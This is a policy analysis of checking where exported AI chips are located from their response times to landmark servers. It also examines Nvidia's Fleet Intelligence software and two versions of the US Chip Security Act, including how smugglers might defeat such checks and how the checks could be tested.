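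## Estimating a chip's location from its response time

Delay-based location verification uses a chip's response time to set a limit on how far away the chip can be. A reply forwarded from a GPU in China arrives late, even though its signature is valid.

A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, measures the time between sending the chip an attestation challenge and receiving the signed reply. The reply must be signed because any computer at the declared address can answer an ordinary ping, a short message that measures response time. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of the chip company Rambus calls this problem "solvable with authenticated network connectivity".

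A satellite receiver would be far more precise. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, puts the error of satellite positioning at roughly 3 to 100 metres, compared with 10 to 1,000 kilometres for methods that use response times. But buildings can block satellite signals, as they do for cargo trackers, and researchers have faked the signals for about $200. An internet address is also unreliable, because a customer can disguise it with a virtual private network (VPN). A VPN can't make a reply arrive early, though, and usually delays it by adding a detour.

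### From milliseconds to kilometres

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond, which is two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to reach the chip and come back, so a reply after *t* milliseconds means that the chip is at most *D* kilometres away, where

*D* = 100 × *t*

IAPS multiplies the one-way time by 200 instead, which gives the same result.

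Suppose a landmark in Kuala Lumpur receives a signed reply after 5 milliseconds. The chip is then within 500 km. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km away, so a reply from a chip there would have taken at least 25 milliseconds, even if a computer in Kuala Lumpur had forwarded it. If the key is still in the chip, the valid signature and the elapsed time are enough to conclude that the chip was not in Shenzhen when it replied.

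The same reply to a landmark in Hanoi would prove much less. Nanning, in China, is only about 330 km from Hanoi, and the nearest part of the border is about 140 km away. To exclude China with this landmark alone, the reply would have to arrive within about 1.4 milliseconds. A chip in Hanoi might reply that quickly, but that time also has to include signing the reply.

Each millisecond that a chip spends signing adds 100 km to the limit. If signing took 20 milliseconds, the Kuala Lumpur reply would arrive after 25 milliseconds and could no longer exclude Shenzhen. The landmark could subtract the usual signing time, but a smuggler who could sign faster could use the time saved to hide extra distance.

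The GPU also has to produce the signature during the timed exchange. An unsigned implementation plan, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips* and informed by interviews with seven professors, explains that most GPUs can't run the exchange themselves, so the server's ordinary processor has to pass the messages on. If that processor could answer the timed message by itself and collect the GPU's signature later, it could pass the check from Kuala Lumpur while the GPU was in Shenzhen.

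IAPS worked through an example with real network data. The average one-way time between data centres in Osaka and Tokyo was 4.665 milliseconds, so a landmark in Osaka would place a chip in Tokyo within 933 km. This makes it implausible that the chip is in China. A circle of that radius includes part of North Korea, but such a fast connection from there is extremely unlikely. Tokyo is about 400 km from Osaka, so even with a good connection the limit was more than twice the true distance. For a chip in Shanghai, the one-way time to Osaka was 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 km. A circle that large covers all of Japan and most of China, so the result fits both an honest customer and a smuggler.

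### Why a slow reply is inconclusive

A fast reply rules out distant places, but a slow one doesn't show that the chip is far away. The route internet traffic takes depends on the available cables and the commercial agreements between network operators, so it can be longer than the direct distance. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York goes through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki. It travels 11,050 km, while the direct distance is about 7,500 km.

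Some detours add much more delay. The average response time between Seoul and Shanghai was about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far away. At 100 km per millisecond, 356 milliseconds gives a maximum distance of 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a response time above 200 milliseconds cannot rule out any location.

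A smuggler can also delay replies, which makes the circle larger, but the circle still contains the chip's true location. IAPS therefore suggests a fixed time limit. If a reply takes longer, the check has failed to rule out a restricted location. Regulators could then assume the chip is in one, as O'Gara and colleagues suggest. Mulligan (2025), in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, adds that an unusually large area of possible locations could itself be a warning sign.

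How well this works depends on how often honest customers have slow connections. Near Kuala Lumpur, a cut-off of about 18 milliseconds would exclude even Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, and still leave plenty of time for data to take indirect routes. Near Hanoi, the cut-off would have to be so short that many honest customers would fail. A regulator who treated all of them as suspects would soon have more cases than its inspectors could handle.

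The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, recommends software that lets an owner prove that a chip is not in China (CNAS 2025). This suits the method because an honest owner has a reason to fix a slow connection, for instance by paying for a more direct line to a landmark. A smuggler in Shenzhen can't pass this way, because even the best possible line to Kuala Lumpur takes 25 milliseconds.

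Signals can travel faster outside fibre, for example by radio or by laser links between satellites. A regulator could allow for this by using the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond. A 5-millisecond reply would then place the chip within 750 km instead of 500, and no equipment could send a signal faster. But after moderate experimentation with real response times, IAPS found that this stricter test would often fail to clear chips that really were near a landmark, perhaps more than half the time. The test is still practical where the nearest restricted country is far away. For example, a chip in Shenzhen would need almost 17 milliseconds to reply to Kuala Lumpur even at the speed of light in a vacuum.

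Repeating the measurement also helps. Congestion can only add time, so a landmark can send a series of pings, typically 20, and keep the fastest reply. The unsigned plan also recommends comparing results over hours or days and flagging a chip only if its results are consistently suspicious. Repetition removes the effect of a busy network, but not of a permanent detour, which slows every reply.

A change in a chip's usual response time can be more informative than a single slow reply. If a chip has answered a server in Kuala Lumpur in 4 milliseconds for a year and now takes 40, either somebody has moved it or the network has changed. An investigator could also time replies from other computers at the same address, because a network change would probably delay those replies too.

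### Combining several landmarks

Each landmark gives a circle, and the chip must be inside all of them. For example, a chip might be in a data centre in Vinh, a Vietnamese city about 260 km south of Hanoi and 400 km from Da Nang. If it replies to Hanoi in 5 milliseconds, it is within 500 km of Hanoi, an area that includes Nanning. If it also replies to Da Nang in 6 milliseconds, it is within 600 km of Da Nang. Nanning is about 750 km from Da Nang, so the second landmark excludes it.

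The overlap still includes part of Hainan. If the replies took 3 milliseconds to Hanoi and 5.5 to Da Nang, the overlap would exclude all of China, but the Hanoi signal would need an almost straight cable. More landmarks would help only if some had fast connections to the chip. A distant landmark with a 100-millisecond response time adds a circle with a radius of 10,000 km, which is too large to help here.

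Researchers who locate ordinary computers usually want a smaller area than these physical limits give. They therefore measure response times between landmarks at known positions and estimate how far a signal usually travels in a given time. According to *GeoFINDR* (Ider and Laurent, 2025), the first software for locating cloud data did this by fitting a straight line to response times between servers in PlanetLab, a research network. *GeoFINDR* itself uses landmarks from RIPE Atlas, a public network of measurement devices, and accounts for the possibility that a cloud company lies about where a customer's virtual machine is running.

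The unsigned plan recommends a more cautious calibration. For each response time, the landmarks set a maximum distance so that about 95 per cent of their observations fall within it. About one connection in 20 is therefore fast enough to exceed that maximum.

Calibration makes the estimate more precise but easier to cheat. If signals around Kuala Lumpur usually cover only 50 km for each millisecond of response time, a calibrated system would take a 25-millisecond reply to mean that the chip is within 1,250 km. But a smuggler with a perfectly direct cable could get the same response time from a chip in Shenzhen, 2,500 km away. An estimate based on the physical limit of 100 km per millisecond would still include Shenzhen, because its radius would be 2,500 km.

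Smugglers could get close to such a connection by leasing dark fibre, which is unused capacity in existing cables. IAPS puts the price at roughly $100 to $1,500 per mile per month. A 2,500 km line would cost between about $155,000 and $2.3 million a month, which someone hiding hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers could afford. IAPS considers dark fibre a serious weakness of delay-based methods in general. It is a much smaller problem if a regulator relies only on the physical limit to clear chips, because no fibre line can bring Shenzhen within 5 milliseconds of Kuala Lumpur. Calibrated estimates are better used to decide which of the remaining chips to investigate first.

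### The H100 prototype and the measured errors

Someone has already tried the method on Nvidia's H100. Avellar and Grunewald describe the prototype as successful but "rudimentary", and Transformer reports that it used servers rented from Google Cloud Run. Neither account names the builder or gives the number of chips, the number of landmarks or the error. The prototype is good evidence that an H100 can take part in such a check and that rented servers can time its responses, but it provides no evidence of how often the check is right.

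According to El Español, the company Lucid Computing is working on "sovereignty certificates", signed records of where a device was at a particular time. A certificate would make a location estimate easier to pass on to a regulator, but it could not be more reliable than the response-time measurement it is based on.

The published accuracy figures come from research on ordinary internet-connected computers. IAPS cites a 2023 method by Ma and colleagues with a median error below 10 km, given excellent landmark coverage. The unsigned plan reports a median error below 100 km in Europe, where researchers used 80 landmarks from a network of 3,500 nodes, and similar precision in the United States with 450 landmarks. Mulligan reports that fewer than 500 landmarks could be enough for good accuracy worldwide.

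Miller and Feldgoise's 2026 analysis for CSET found, according to El Español, that even under the best conditions a location check could hardly locate a chip to better than about 20 km. This is less optimistic than the best figure IAPS cites. A check with a 20 km error could still tell most countries apart, but not two data centres in the same region. In fibre, 20 km corresponds to only 0.2 milliseconds of response time, so a slightly slow router or a busy server can easily cause an error of this size.

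Median errors are a poor guide to how well the method would catch smugglers, because half of the errors are larger than the median, and the error for a wrongly cleared chip is likely to be among the largest. Results from Europe and the United States, which have dense networks, may also not apply to Malaysia, Thailand or Vietnam. According to IAPS, most academic work on locating distant devices does not address security, whereas a smuggler has a strong incentive to interfere with the measurement.

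These uncertainties matter little for a chip that is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur, because China is so far away that an estimate could be wrong by several hundred kilometres without confusing the two. They matter a great deal near a border. Gdansk in Poland is only about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so an error equal to the European median could put a chip in the wrong country. O'Gara and colleagues suggest supplementing the timing there with satellite services whose signals are authenticated and so harder to fake, although the owner would probably have to install an antenna.

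### Interference with landmarks, keys and connections

An attacker can shift a calibrated estimate by delaying replies to different landmarks by different amounts. IAPS cites a 2010 study in which Gill and colleagues moved the apparent location by up to 1,000 km this way, with a 74 per cent chance of avoiding detection. Added delay can't help a chip in Shenzhen pass the physical limit, because the chip would need to answer Kuala Lumpur faster.

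Breaking into a landmark would be more effective. If one landmark can clear a chip by itself, an attacker who controls it can make it report a response time of 5 milliseconds for a chip in Shenzhen. A regulator could instead require fast replies to several landmarks with different operators, but honest customers would also find that test harder to pass. In research that IAPS cites, an attacker who manipulated a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated location by about 700 km.

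*BFT-PoLoc* (2024), by Sheng and colleagues, presents a method for tolerating such attacks. It adds cryptographic signatures to the timing messages and combines the measurements so that the method can work even when a large proportion of participants are dishonest. It was designed for blockchain networks, where participants cannot all be assumed honest because they may earn more by lying about their location.

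The choice of landmark sites can also reduce the risk. IAPS warns that China's armed forces could get physical access to a landmark in China. But a check that only has to show that a chip is outside China needs landmarks near the declared location, not in China. A fast reply to a landmark in Shenzhen could prove that a chip was there, but a smuggler could avoid this by delaying the reply.

Someone with a stolen device key could defeat the check without interfering with the network. They could load the key into a computer in Kuala Lumpur, which would answer within 5 milliseconds while the GPU worked in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel therefore want to identify the GPU by its timing fingerprint instead of a key.

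The check also requires each owner to let the landmarks' messages through, because company firewalls normally block messages from unknown computers. A GPU can answer while idle, but only if it has power and a network connection. The method therefore can't detect diversion in transit or storage until somebody notices that the expected replies haven't started.

### What the landmarks would cost

In 2024, Brass and Aarne estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. They expected to need several dozen landmark servers at most, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year after that, though they called these prices "extremely tentative". At the top of both ranges, 36 servers would cost about $810,000 over three years, which leaves little of the $1 million for software development.

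Later sources give a higher estimate. In September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for firmware development alone and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks, crediting these figures to Brass and Aarne. The range for the landmarks matches an estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, which Transformer attributed to IAPS in 2025. The higher estimate differs from the earlier one in both the number of servers and the cost of running each.

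Even the highest estimate is small compared with the trade the landmarks would monitor. A year of the most expensive landmark network would cost about as much as the 30 servers that Malaysian customs seized in October 2026. But the estimates cover only the technology, not the staff who would have to contact or visit customers whose chips the check could not clear. If many honest customers failed the check, that work could easily cost more than the landmarks.

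### How to test the method

The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of a public trial with AI chips in known places. The organisers would have to confirm each chip's location in person beforehand and include many different networks, particularly in South-East Asia and near the borders of restricted countries. The open questions that O'Gara and colleagues list include how accurate the check can be in these regions, how to limit false alarms, and how to scale it to millions of chips.

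The organisers could avoid sending controlled chips to China by treating Singapore as the forbidden country. They could declare a group of GPUs to be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, and secretly run some of them in Singapore. The landmark operators should not know which ones. The organisers could time replies from ordinary computers in China to see how quickly signals can arrive from there.

A trial should count its sample size in data centres rather than chips, because all the GPUs in one building usually share an internet connection. If one passes because of an unusually fast route, the others probably will too. The trial should also last several months, so that it includes cable faults, route changes and periods when the GPUs are busy.

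The results should show what happened at every site, including those that never replied. Here is a hypothetical example:

| True location | Sites | Cleared | Reply too slow | No reply |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| As declared | 200 | 150 | 10 | 40 |
| Diverted | 50 | 1 | 19 | 30 |

If the organisers left out the sites that did not reply, they could report that only 10 of 160 honest sites had failed, a false-alarm rate of about 6 per cent. But a regulator who had to follow up every site the check did not clear would contact 50 of the 200 honest sites, or 25 per cent. Both figures are correct, but publishing only the first would greatly understate the cost of running the system.

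The check missed one of the 50 diversions, or 2 per cent. With so few diverted sites, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 10 per cent. The trial results should also include whether the missed site was close to a border, because a system that misses a chip 100 km away may still be very good at detecting one 2,500 km away.

Finally, an independent team should try to get chips cleared from the wrong place. It should have the resources a well-funded smuggler might have: the server, time in a laboratory, forwarding computers and leased fibre. In some tests, it should also control a landmark. Sponsors rarely paid for rigorous blind tests of Johnston's attacks on seals, so the organisers should set aside money for this work from the start. For each attack, the team should publish the cost, the greatest distance at which a chip still passed, and whether the landmark operators noticed anything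 unusual.

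## Location checks required by Nvidia and proposed in US law

Nvidia now requires some of its customers to install Fleet Intelligence, software that can estimate where their GPUs are. Members of Congress have proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require exported data-centre chips to have some protection against diversion. Both can involve the response-time method, and both focus much more on where chips are than on what is in a shipment.

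### From optional software to a condition

Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an optional service that customers would install themselves. Data-centre operators could use it to monitor power, temperature and errors, and to find failing parts early. Nvidia did not mention smuggling in the announcement, and it wrote that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches (which would let someone disable a chip remotely) or backdoors (hidden ways into a system).

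Nvidia described the service differently to journalists. It told Wccftech that the service included "location verification technology" that could indicate the country where a chip was operating. According to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, which relays a Reuters report, the software estimates location from the communication delay between a GPU and Nvidia's servers. The estimate is supposedly about as accurate as one based on an internet address. This account doesn't contradict Nvidia's denial, because software can measure the delay without tracking hardware.

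Jacobs argued in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software was unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to use it. That was a fair criticism of the optional version, since a smuggler would have no reason to enrol, and Nvidia could not treat a customer's failure to enrol as suspicious while many honest customers had not enrolled either.

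Nvidia released the service free to all its data-centre customers in May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed people familiar with the requirements, that Nvidia then began requiring cloud providers in the region to enrol if they wanted to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips. It was unclear whether existing partners would also have to enrol.

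On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced a broader requirement, under which non-American neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) will have to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia said this would "help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia will also continue to visit customers after delivery to check that its products are still where they are permitted to be.

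Nvidia did not give a start date or explain exactly how it would verify locations during audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It also did not disclose any penalties for customers that fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. The threat of losing future deliveries could still push a company that needs new GPUs every year to comply, but it would have little effect on a shell company that plans to disappear after one purchase. Such a company might also buy through a reseller and never present itself as a neocloud.

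### What the software collects

The customer installs a program called an agent on each server. According to Nvidia's *Architecture*, the agent reads GPU data through Nvidia's driver and management software, and gets data about the processor, memory, disks and network from the operating system. The agent uses these data to assess the server's health and can send the results to Nvidia's cloud service.

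The data include the GPU models, driver versions, network interfaces and an identifier for the whole machine. The agent also reports the GPUs' utilization, power draw, temperature and errors. These readings could be useful to an inspector even without a location. For example, a server that has drawn almost no power for six months may be idle, and the inspector could ask why somebody bought it.

To enrol a server, the operator gets a token from Nvidia's website and runs a command. The operator can also name a "compute zone", a group of machines in the same place. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, customers originally assigned these zones on the website. Since version 1.4.2 of the service, the agent has supplied the zone, as Nvidia's *Inventory* explains.

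Nvidia's *Usage* shows that the operator types the zone into the enrolment command and can later overwrite or delete it. A dashboard that lists 200 servers under "Kuala Lumpur" may therefore show only what somebody entered. Zones are useful for organising honest data centres, but they are no better evidence of location than a packing list.

Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes list the service's separate location fields for machines and for compute zones. They do not specify whether the machine's location comes from response times, an internet address or something the operator entered. An inspector who sees a location in a report should therefore ask how Nvidia obtained it.

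### Which data the GPU signs

The strongest data in Fleet Intelligence come from attestation, in which the GPU signs measurements of its firmware and settings. Nvidia says the service checks these measurements once a day or on request and records whether they pass.

Nvidia does not list location among the signed measurements. The signature also does not appear to cover the ordinary readings, such as temperature and power, that the agent collects on the server. The operator controls that server and can read the agent's source code, so a dishonest operator could modify the agent to report invented values. Nvidia's service might detect implausible values, but the operator could copy realistic ones from a working server.

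| Information | How it gets into the service | How a dishonest operator could mislead an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine GPU with approved firmware | The GPU signs measurements | Forward the request to a real GPU elsewhere |
| Temperature, power and use | The agent reads them on the server | Modify the agent |
| Compute zone | The operator types it | Type a false one |
| Inventory report | Nvidia compiles and signs it | Enter false details before Nvidia signs |

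Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on the Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin generations. According to Nvidia's installation instructions, Hopper GPUs can use the agent without attestation. Version 1.4 added Ampere GPUs such as the A100, also without attestation. This is a serious gap because the smuggling cases involved many H100s and H200s. These Hopper GPUs can sign an attestation, but Fleet Intelligence does not currently request one.

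An ordinary computer running a modified agent might therefore be able to pass as a Hopper server with eight healthy GPUs. The agent normally checks for a supported GPU before it enrols a server, but the operator can set it to continue if the check fails. Nvidia may have other checks in its cloud service. Anyone evaluating the system should try this attack before relying on its count of older GPUs.

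Since version 1.5, customers have been able to request an inventory report with Nvidia's digital signature. According to Nvidia's *Get inventory report*, they can also download a signed spreadsheet. The signature lets an inspector confirm that the report came from Nvidia's service and that nobody has edited it since. The signature would still be valid if the report contained a false compute zone when it was signed.

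### Counting the GPUs in a report

A signed report can also be incomplete. Before version 1.4, the agent failed to send its initial machine information if the management software could not detect one of a server's GPUs. Nvidia fixed this, and the agent now reports the GPUs it can find. That is sensible for maintenance, because one faulty GPU should not keep seven working ones out of the report. But an inspector who sees only seven GPUs still has to consult a parts record and ask what happened to the eighth.

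Serial numbers can cause mistakes even when nobody is cheating. Version 1.3 fixed a bug that made the service show duplicate serial numbers for Nvidia's GB200 GPUs. An inspector who counted distinct serial numbers before the fix could have concluded that GPUs were missing. Counting distinct device keys would be safer where attestation is available.

An operator can stop the agent or remove a server from the service with a single command, but the inventory report shows when each server enrolled and when it was removed. Re-enrolling a server does not change its enrolment date. The service can also delete offline machines automatically, but this is off by default, and deleted machines still appear in inventory reports. An inspector should look for servers that enrolled shortly before a visit or disappeared shortly after one.

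In version 1.1, the service kept data for 365 days by default, though customers could change the period. If somebody diverted a server 18 months ago, the useful readings may be gone. An exporter that wants to use the software as evidence should save its own signed report about once a month, because old reports can show changes that are missing from newer ones.

### A false address in Kuala Lumpur

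Suppose an operator buys 100 Blackwell servers for a data centre in Kuala Lumpur but sends them to Shenzhen. The operator installs the agent on all of them, enters "Kuala Lumpur" as the compute zone and sends the agents' traffic through a proxy, an intermediary computer, in Kuala Lumpur. Nvidia's agent can work through a proxy because many companies use one with their firewalls.

The dashboard could then show 800 genuine GPUs in Kuala Lumpur. All would pass attestation if their firmware was intact, and their traffic would come from a Malaysian internet address. Nvidia would have correctly identified every GPU, but the only evidence of their location would be a typed name and a proxy's address.

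A response-time check could expose the proxy, but only if Nvidia times the GPU's signature and not just the connection to the agent. Nvidia does not seem to have published which it measures. Its enrolment process already gives the agent an address for obtaining random numbers, one of the things it would need to time the signature.

The agent's source code is public, so outsiders can check what it collects, but they cannot use the code to check how Nvidia's own servers turn a delay into a location. No independent test of the location estimates seems to be public, and Nvidia's description of the service does not include an error rate for them.

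An independent team could run a useful first test with one Blackwell server in Singapore and a proxy in Kuala Lumpur. The team would enrol the server with a false compute zone, then check whether the service accepted the location, flagged a contradiction or reported Singapore. It could repeat the test with a Hopper server to see how much protection the service loses without attestation. A few such tests would show whether the simplest deception works, but would not establish an error rate.

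### Who can see the results

Customers can see their own servers in the dashboard and download the data. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* API reference describes access keys with separate permissions for viewing inventory, reports and alerts, and for managing the inventory. A cloud provider and the customer renting its servers can see some of the same faults, but each manages its own notifications.

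The data go to a cloud service that Nvidia runs and also uses to collect anonymous information about faults. But Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software. It is unclear how Nvidia will change this for the neoclouds that now have to enrol. Requiring customers to install the agent would achieve much less if Nvidia's compliance staff could see the results only when customers chose to share them.

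TecnoAndroid describes the software as a way for customers to prove the identity and location of their equipment during BIS checks, while TechRadar describes Nvidia as doing the verifying. The difference matters because customers can filter an inventory report by compute zone, group and label, so an operator with one legitimate data centre and one suspicious one could produce a genuine signed report that covers only the first. BIS should therefore get the complete report directly from Nvidia and compare it with the sales records of Nvidia and the server builder.

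### What 100,000 GPUs means

Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, or at least 12,500 servers at eight GPUs each, so the software works on a large scale. For comparison, the servers that Company-1 bought in the New York case would have held about 50,000 GPUs if each server cost $400,000.

Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* observes that the 100,000 figure does not show what share of exported GPUs the service covers, because Nvidia did not give the total. Nvidia says it has run "hundreds of thousands" of GPUs in its own DGX Cloud, probably more than the service covers. Some of the 100,000 may be in the United States, where export diversion is not yet an issue, and Nvidia did not say how many are Hopper GPUs without attestation.

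Even complete coverage would not show how well the software detects smuggling. The customers who enrolled while enrollment was optional were probably more honest than average. Nvidia could publish more useful figures: how many GPUs each non-American neocloud bought, how many of those have enrolled, how many have passed attestation, and how many have a location that Nvidia measured itself. Its staff could then visit the neoclouds that have enrolled fewer GPUs than they bought.

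### Two versions of the Chip Security Act

Nvidia can set conditions only for its own customers, whereas the Chip Security Act would apply to every company that exports the relevant chips. Breaking the Act's rules would violate US export-control law.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) is a July replacement text that shows changes to an earlier version of the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered another, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), as an amendment to the annual defence bill. It keeps the basic idea of the July draft but changes what the location check has to prove. The amendment has no legal force unless Congress adopts it and the defence bill becomes law.

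| | July 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Verify the product's location | Reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted it to a destination of concern |
| Deadline | One year after the law takes effect | One year, following a report to Congress within 210 days |
| Reporting | Licence holders must report credible information about diversion or tampering | The Commerce Department may require a report when a check fails to rule out diversion |
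| Who must supply records | Licence holders | Anyone involved in design, manufacture, sale, distribution or export |
| Notice to Congress before a waiver | 7 days | 30 days |

The new main requirement is narrower because the check would only have to detect whether chips are in a "destination of concern", which means a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or another country that the Commerce Department adds. Moving servers from a licensed data centre in Malaysia to an unlicensed one in Thailand might violate the licence, but the check would not have to detect it. Nor would it have to detect that a company headquartered in China had taken over the servers without moving them.

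This focus suits the response-time method, which can rule out a distant country more easily than it can identify a building. The department could also vary its requirements by region and company. It might accept a remote check in central Malaysia but require visits near the Chinese border.

The amendment would cover chips and computers for data centres, but not ordinary processors or chips that mainly direct network traffic. It would not apply to products inside the United States. In Operation Gatekeeper, straw purchasers allegedly claimed that some GPUs were for American customers, and smugglers who lie about the destination will not submit their chips for an export check. The law would help in such cases only if Nvidia built the mechanism into the firmware of all its GPUs, including those for American buyers.

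### Which checks would count

Both versions list on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination, confirmation by certain companies that all the products are still there, and location checks that use a trusted landmark server. The Commerce Department could also accept other methods, which under the June amendment have to show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the product to a destination of concern.

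The companies' confirmations, which Huizenga calls "attestations", are statements by people rather than signed replies from chips. They could come from an American company, its subsidiary or another organisation that the department considers reliable. An American company would have to show that it had continuous and secure control of the products, including their repair and disposal. This could work well for a large American cloud company that runs its own data centre abroad, but a statement from a company that only sold the servers would be much less convincing.

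The inventory option comes closest to verifying contents, but the amendment does not specify what an inspector must do. The department might accept a count of labels, or it could require the inspector to power up every GPU. If it accepted a label count, an inspection could satisfy the law using the kind of check that the group in the New York case allegedly prepared its dummy servers for.

No clause requires anyone to verify the contents of a carton before or during shipment. The definition includes a "physical security mechanism", a term broad enough that the department could consider seals or even RFID tags. Relying on a tag alone would be hard to justify, because the main requirement is to verify reliably whether someone has diverted the product. Testing the contents at the factory, sealing the carton for the journey and testing the contents again at the destination would be easier to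 justify.

The amendment would also let the department keep a record of each covered product, its location and its current user. The department could require designers, server builders, distributors and others to provide the information. This would help fill the gap in existing records, especially if the department also asked which device keys belonged to which server. An inspector could then check that a server contained the expected GPUs, rather than only that it contained eight.

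### When companies would have to report

Under the U.S. House of Representatives draft, a licence holder would have to report credible information that a product was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. A GPU's failure to reply might not meet this standard, because it could have an innocent cause. An exporter that made little effort to investigate might also have little credible information to report.

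The June amendment would let the department require a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a product had not been diverted. A company would first get a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. This requirement would make it harder to ignore missing replies, but it could produce many more reports. In the hypothetical trial in the previous section, the check failed to clear 50 of 200 honest sites. If half of them solved the problem during the grace period, BIS would still receive 25 reports about honest customers.

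The length of the grace period in the final rule is therefore important. A week may be too short for a data centre waiting for a network engineer, but three months would give a smuggler plenty of time to move the servers. The department could require a notice after a week and a full explanation after a month, with faster reporting if there is physical evidence of tampering.

### Testing before or after the requirement

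The July draft called for an assessment of possible improvements within one year. The June amendment adds an earlier assessment that would begin as soon as the law took effect. The Commerce Department would have to identify mechanisms, estimate their costs and recommend a set that would "effectively detect diversion and smuggling". It would also have to consult companies, security experts and researchers, then publish proposed rules within 270 days.

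A second assessment would follow within two years, with annual updates for three more years. In it, the department would have to examine how easily someone could disable or manipulate the improved mechanisms, and estimate the cost of defeating them on a large scale. Johnston's team collected the same kind of information about seals. It would be very useful here, because a cost of $10,000 could deter many smugglers if they had to pay it for each GPU, but hardly any if it covered a whole data centre.

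But the second assessment could arrive a year after the first mechanisms became compulsory. The first assessment has to recommend effective methods, but the amendment does not explicitly require an estimate of the cost of attacking them. The department could make one anyway, and should do so before writing the main rule, because exporters will resist replacing a system they have just installed.

The July draft also suggests a dispute over how far improvements should go. Under the earlier version, the department would have studied ways to verify what people use the chips for and to change how chips work after someone acquires them illegally. The drafters apparently removed both, and neither is in the June amendment. This left the bill focused on finding diverted chips, which is less intrusive than monitoring or disabling them.

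### Security, privacy and cost

Nvidia has objected most strongly to features that could disable a chip. In August 2025, it argued that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). It said such features would create vulnerabilities that hackers could exploit. China's cyberspace regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors days earlier, so the company had a commercial reason to reassure Chinese customers as well as a technical reason to oppose secret access.

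The technical argument is good against kill switches, because if one command could disable thousands of GPUs, a hacker who stole the ability to send it could shut down a hospital's or a bank's computers. The argument is much weaker against a location check, which only requires a GPU to sign a random number and reply quickly. Nvidia's GPUs can already sign such numbers, and the company now requires some customers to use software that it promotes for verifying location.

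Supporters of the bill can also point to its limits. Neither version directs the Commerce Department to require kill switches or geofencing, which makes a chip stop working outside an approved area. The June amendment also does not direct it to require physical changes to hardware for location checks. But these clauses do not ban such requirements, so a foreign customer could reasonably worry that the department might use other powers to impose them later. Congress could address this worry more convincingly by prohibiting kill switches outright.

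Monitoring software has its own security risks. The Fleet Intelligence agent runs on the server, needs administrator rights to install and sends data to an outside service. Like other software, it needs routine maintenance. Version 1.2 tightened several of its encrypted connections and blocked outside access to the agent in some installations. Nvidia says the agent can only read data and cannot change a server's configuration, which outsiders can check in the source code.

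Privacy is a stronger objection to Fleet Intelligence than to location checks in general. Nvidia says the agent collects only data about machines, so customers do not have to share their models or files. But a neocloud may not want its supplier to know how busy its GPUs are, particularly as Nvidia has its own cloud business. A location check needs only the GPU's identity, its signed reply and the response time. A regulator could require these and let customers decide whether to share data on temperature, power and use. The June amendment also requires the department to work out how its rules would apply in countries whose laws restrict sending data abroad.

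Nvidia provides the software free and says it should use less than 500 megabytes of memory and under 1 per cent of a server's processor capacity. The main burdens are likely to be staff time and delayed sales. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server company International Computer Concepts, told Martin that honest customers in Malaysia already faced "an entirely new layer of compliance" because of the November licensing rule. But he said his company would readily adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval. He has an interest in selling more servers, and his answer suggests that exporters may accept checks in return for faster licences.

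In the July draft, the sponsors likewise argue that better protection against smuggling could allow larger shipments to more countries, and they propose faster licence processing for products with improved mechanisms. Whether exporters gain or lose from the bill would therefore depend partly on whether BIS relaxed its controls. If it added location checks and kept every existing delay, Rudometkin's customers would face another requirement and get little benefit in return.

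Critics can also argue that foreign buyers will choose chips from countries that do not require such checks. The amendment would let the department waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security interests, and if the department's existing powers could not deal with the competing foreign chips. These conditions are demanding, and the department would have to give Congress a quantitative justification. For now, buyers who want Nvidia's GPUs badly enough to pay smugglers are unlikely to reject them over a small monitoring program.

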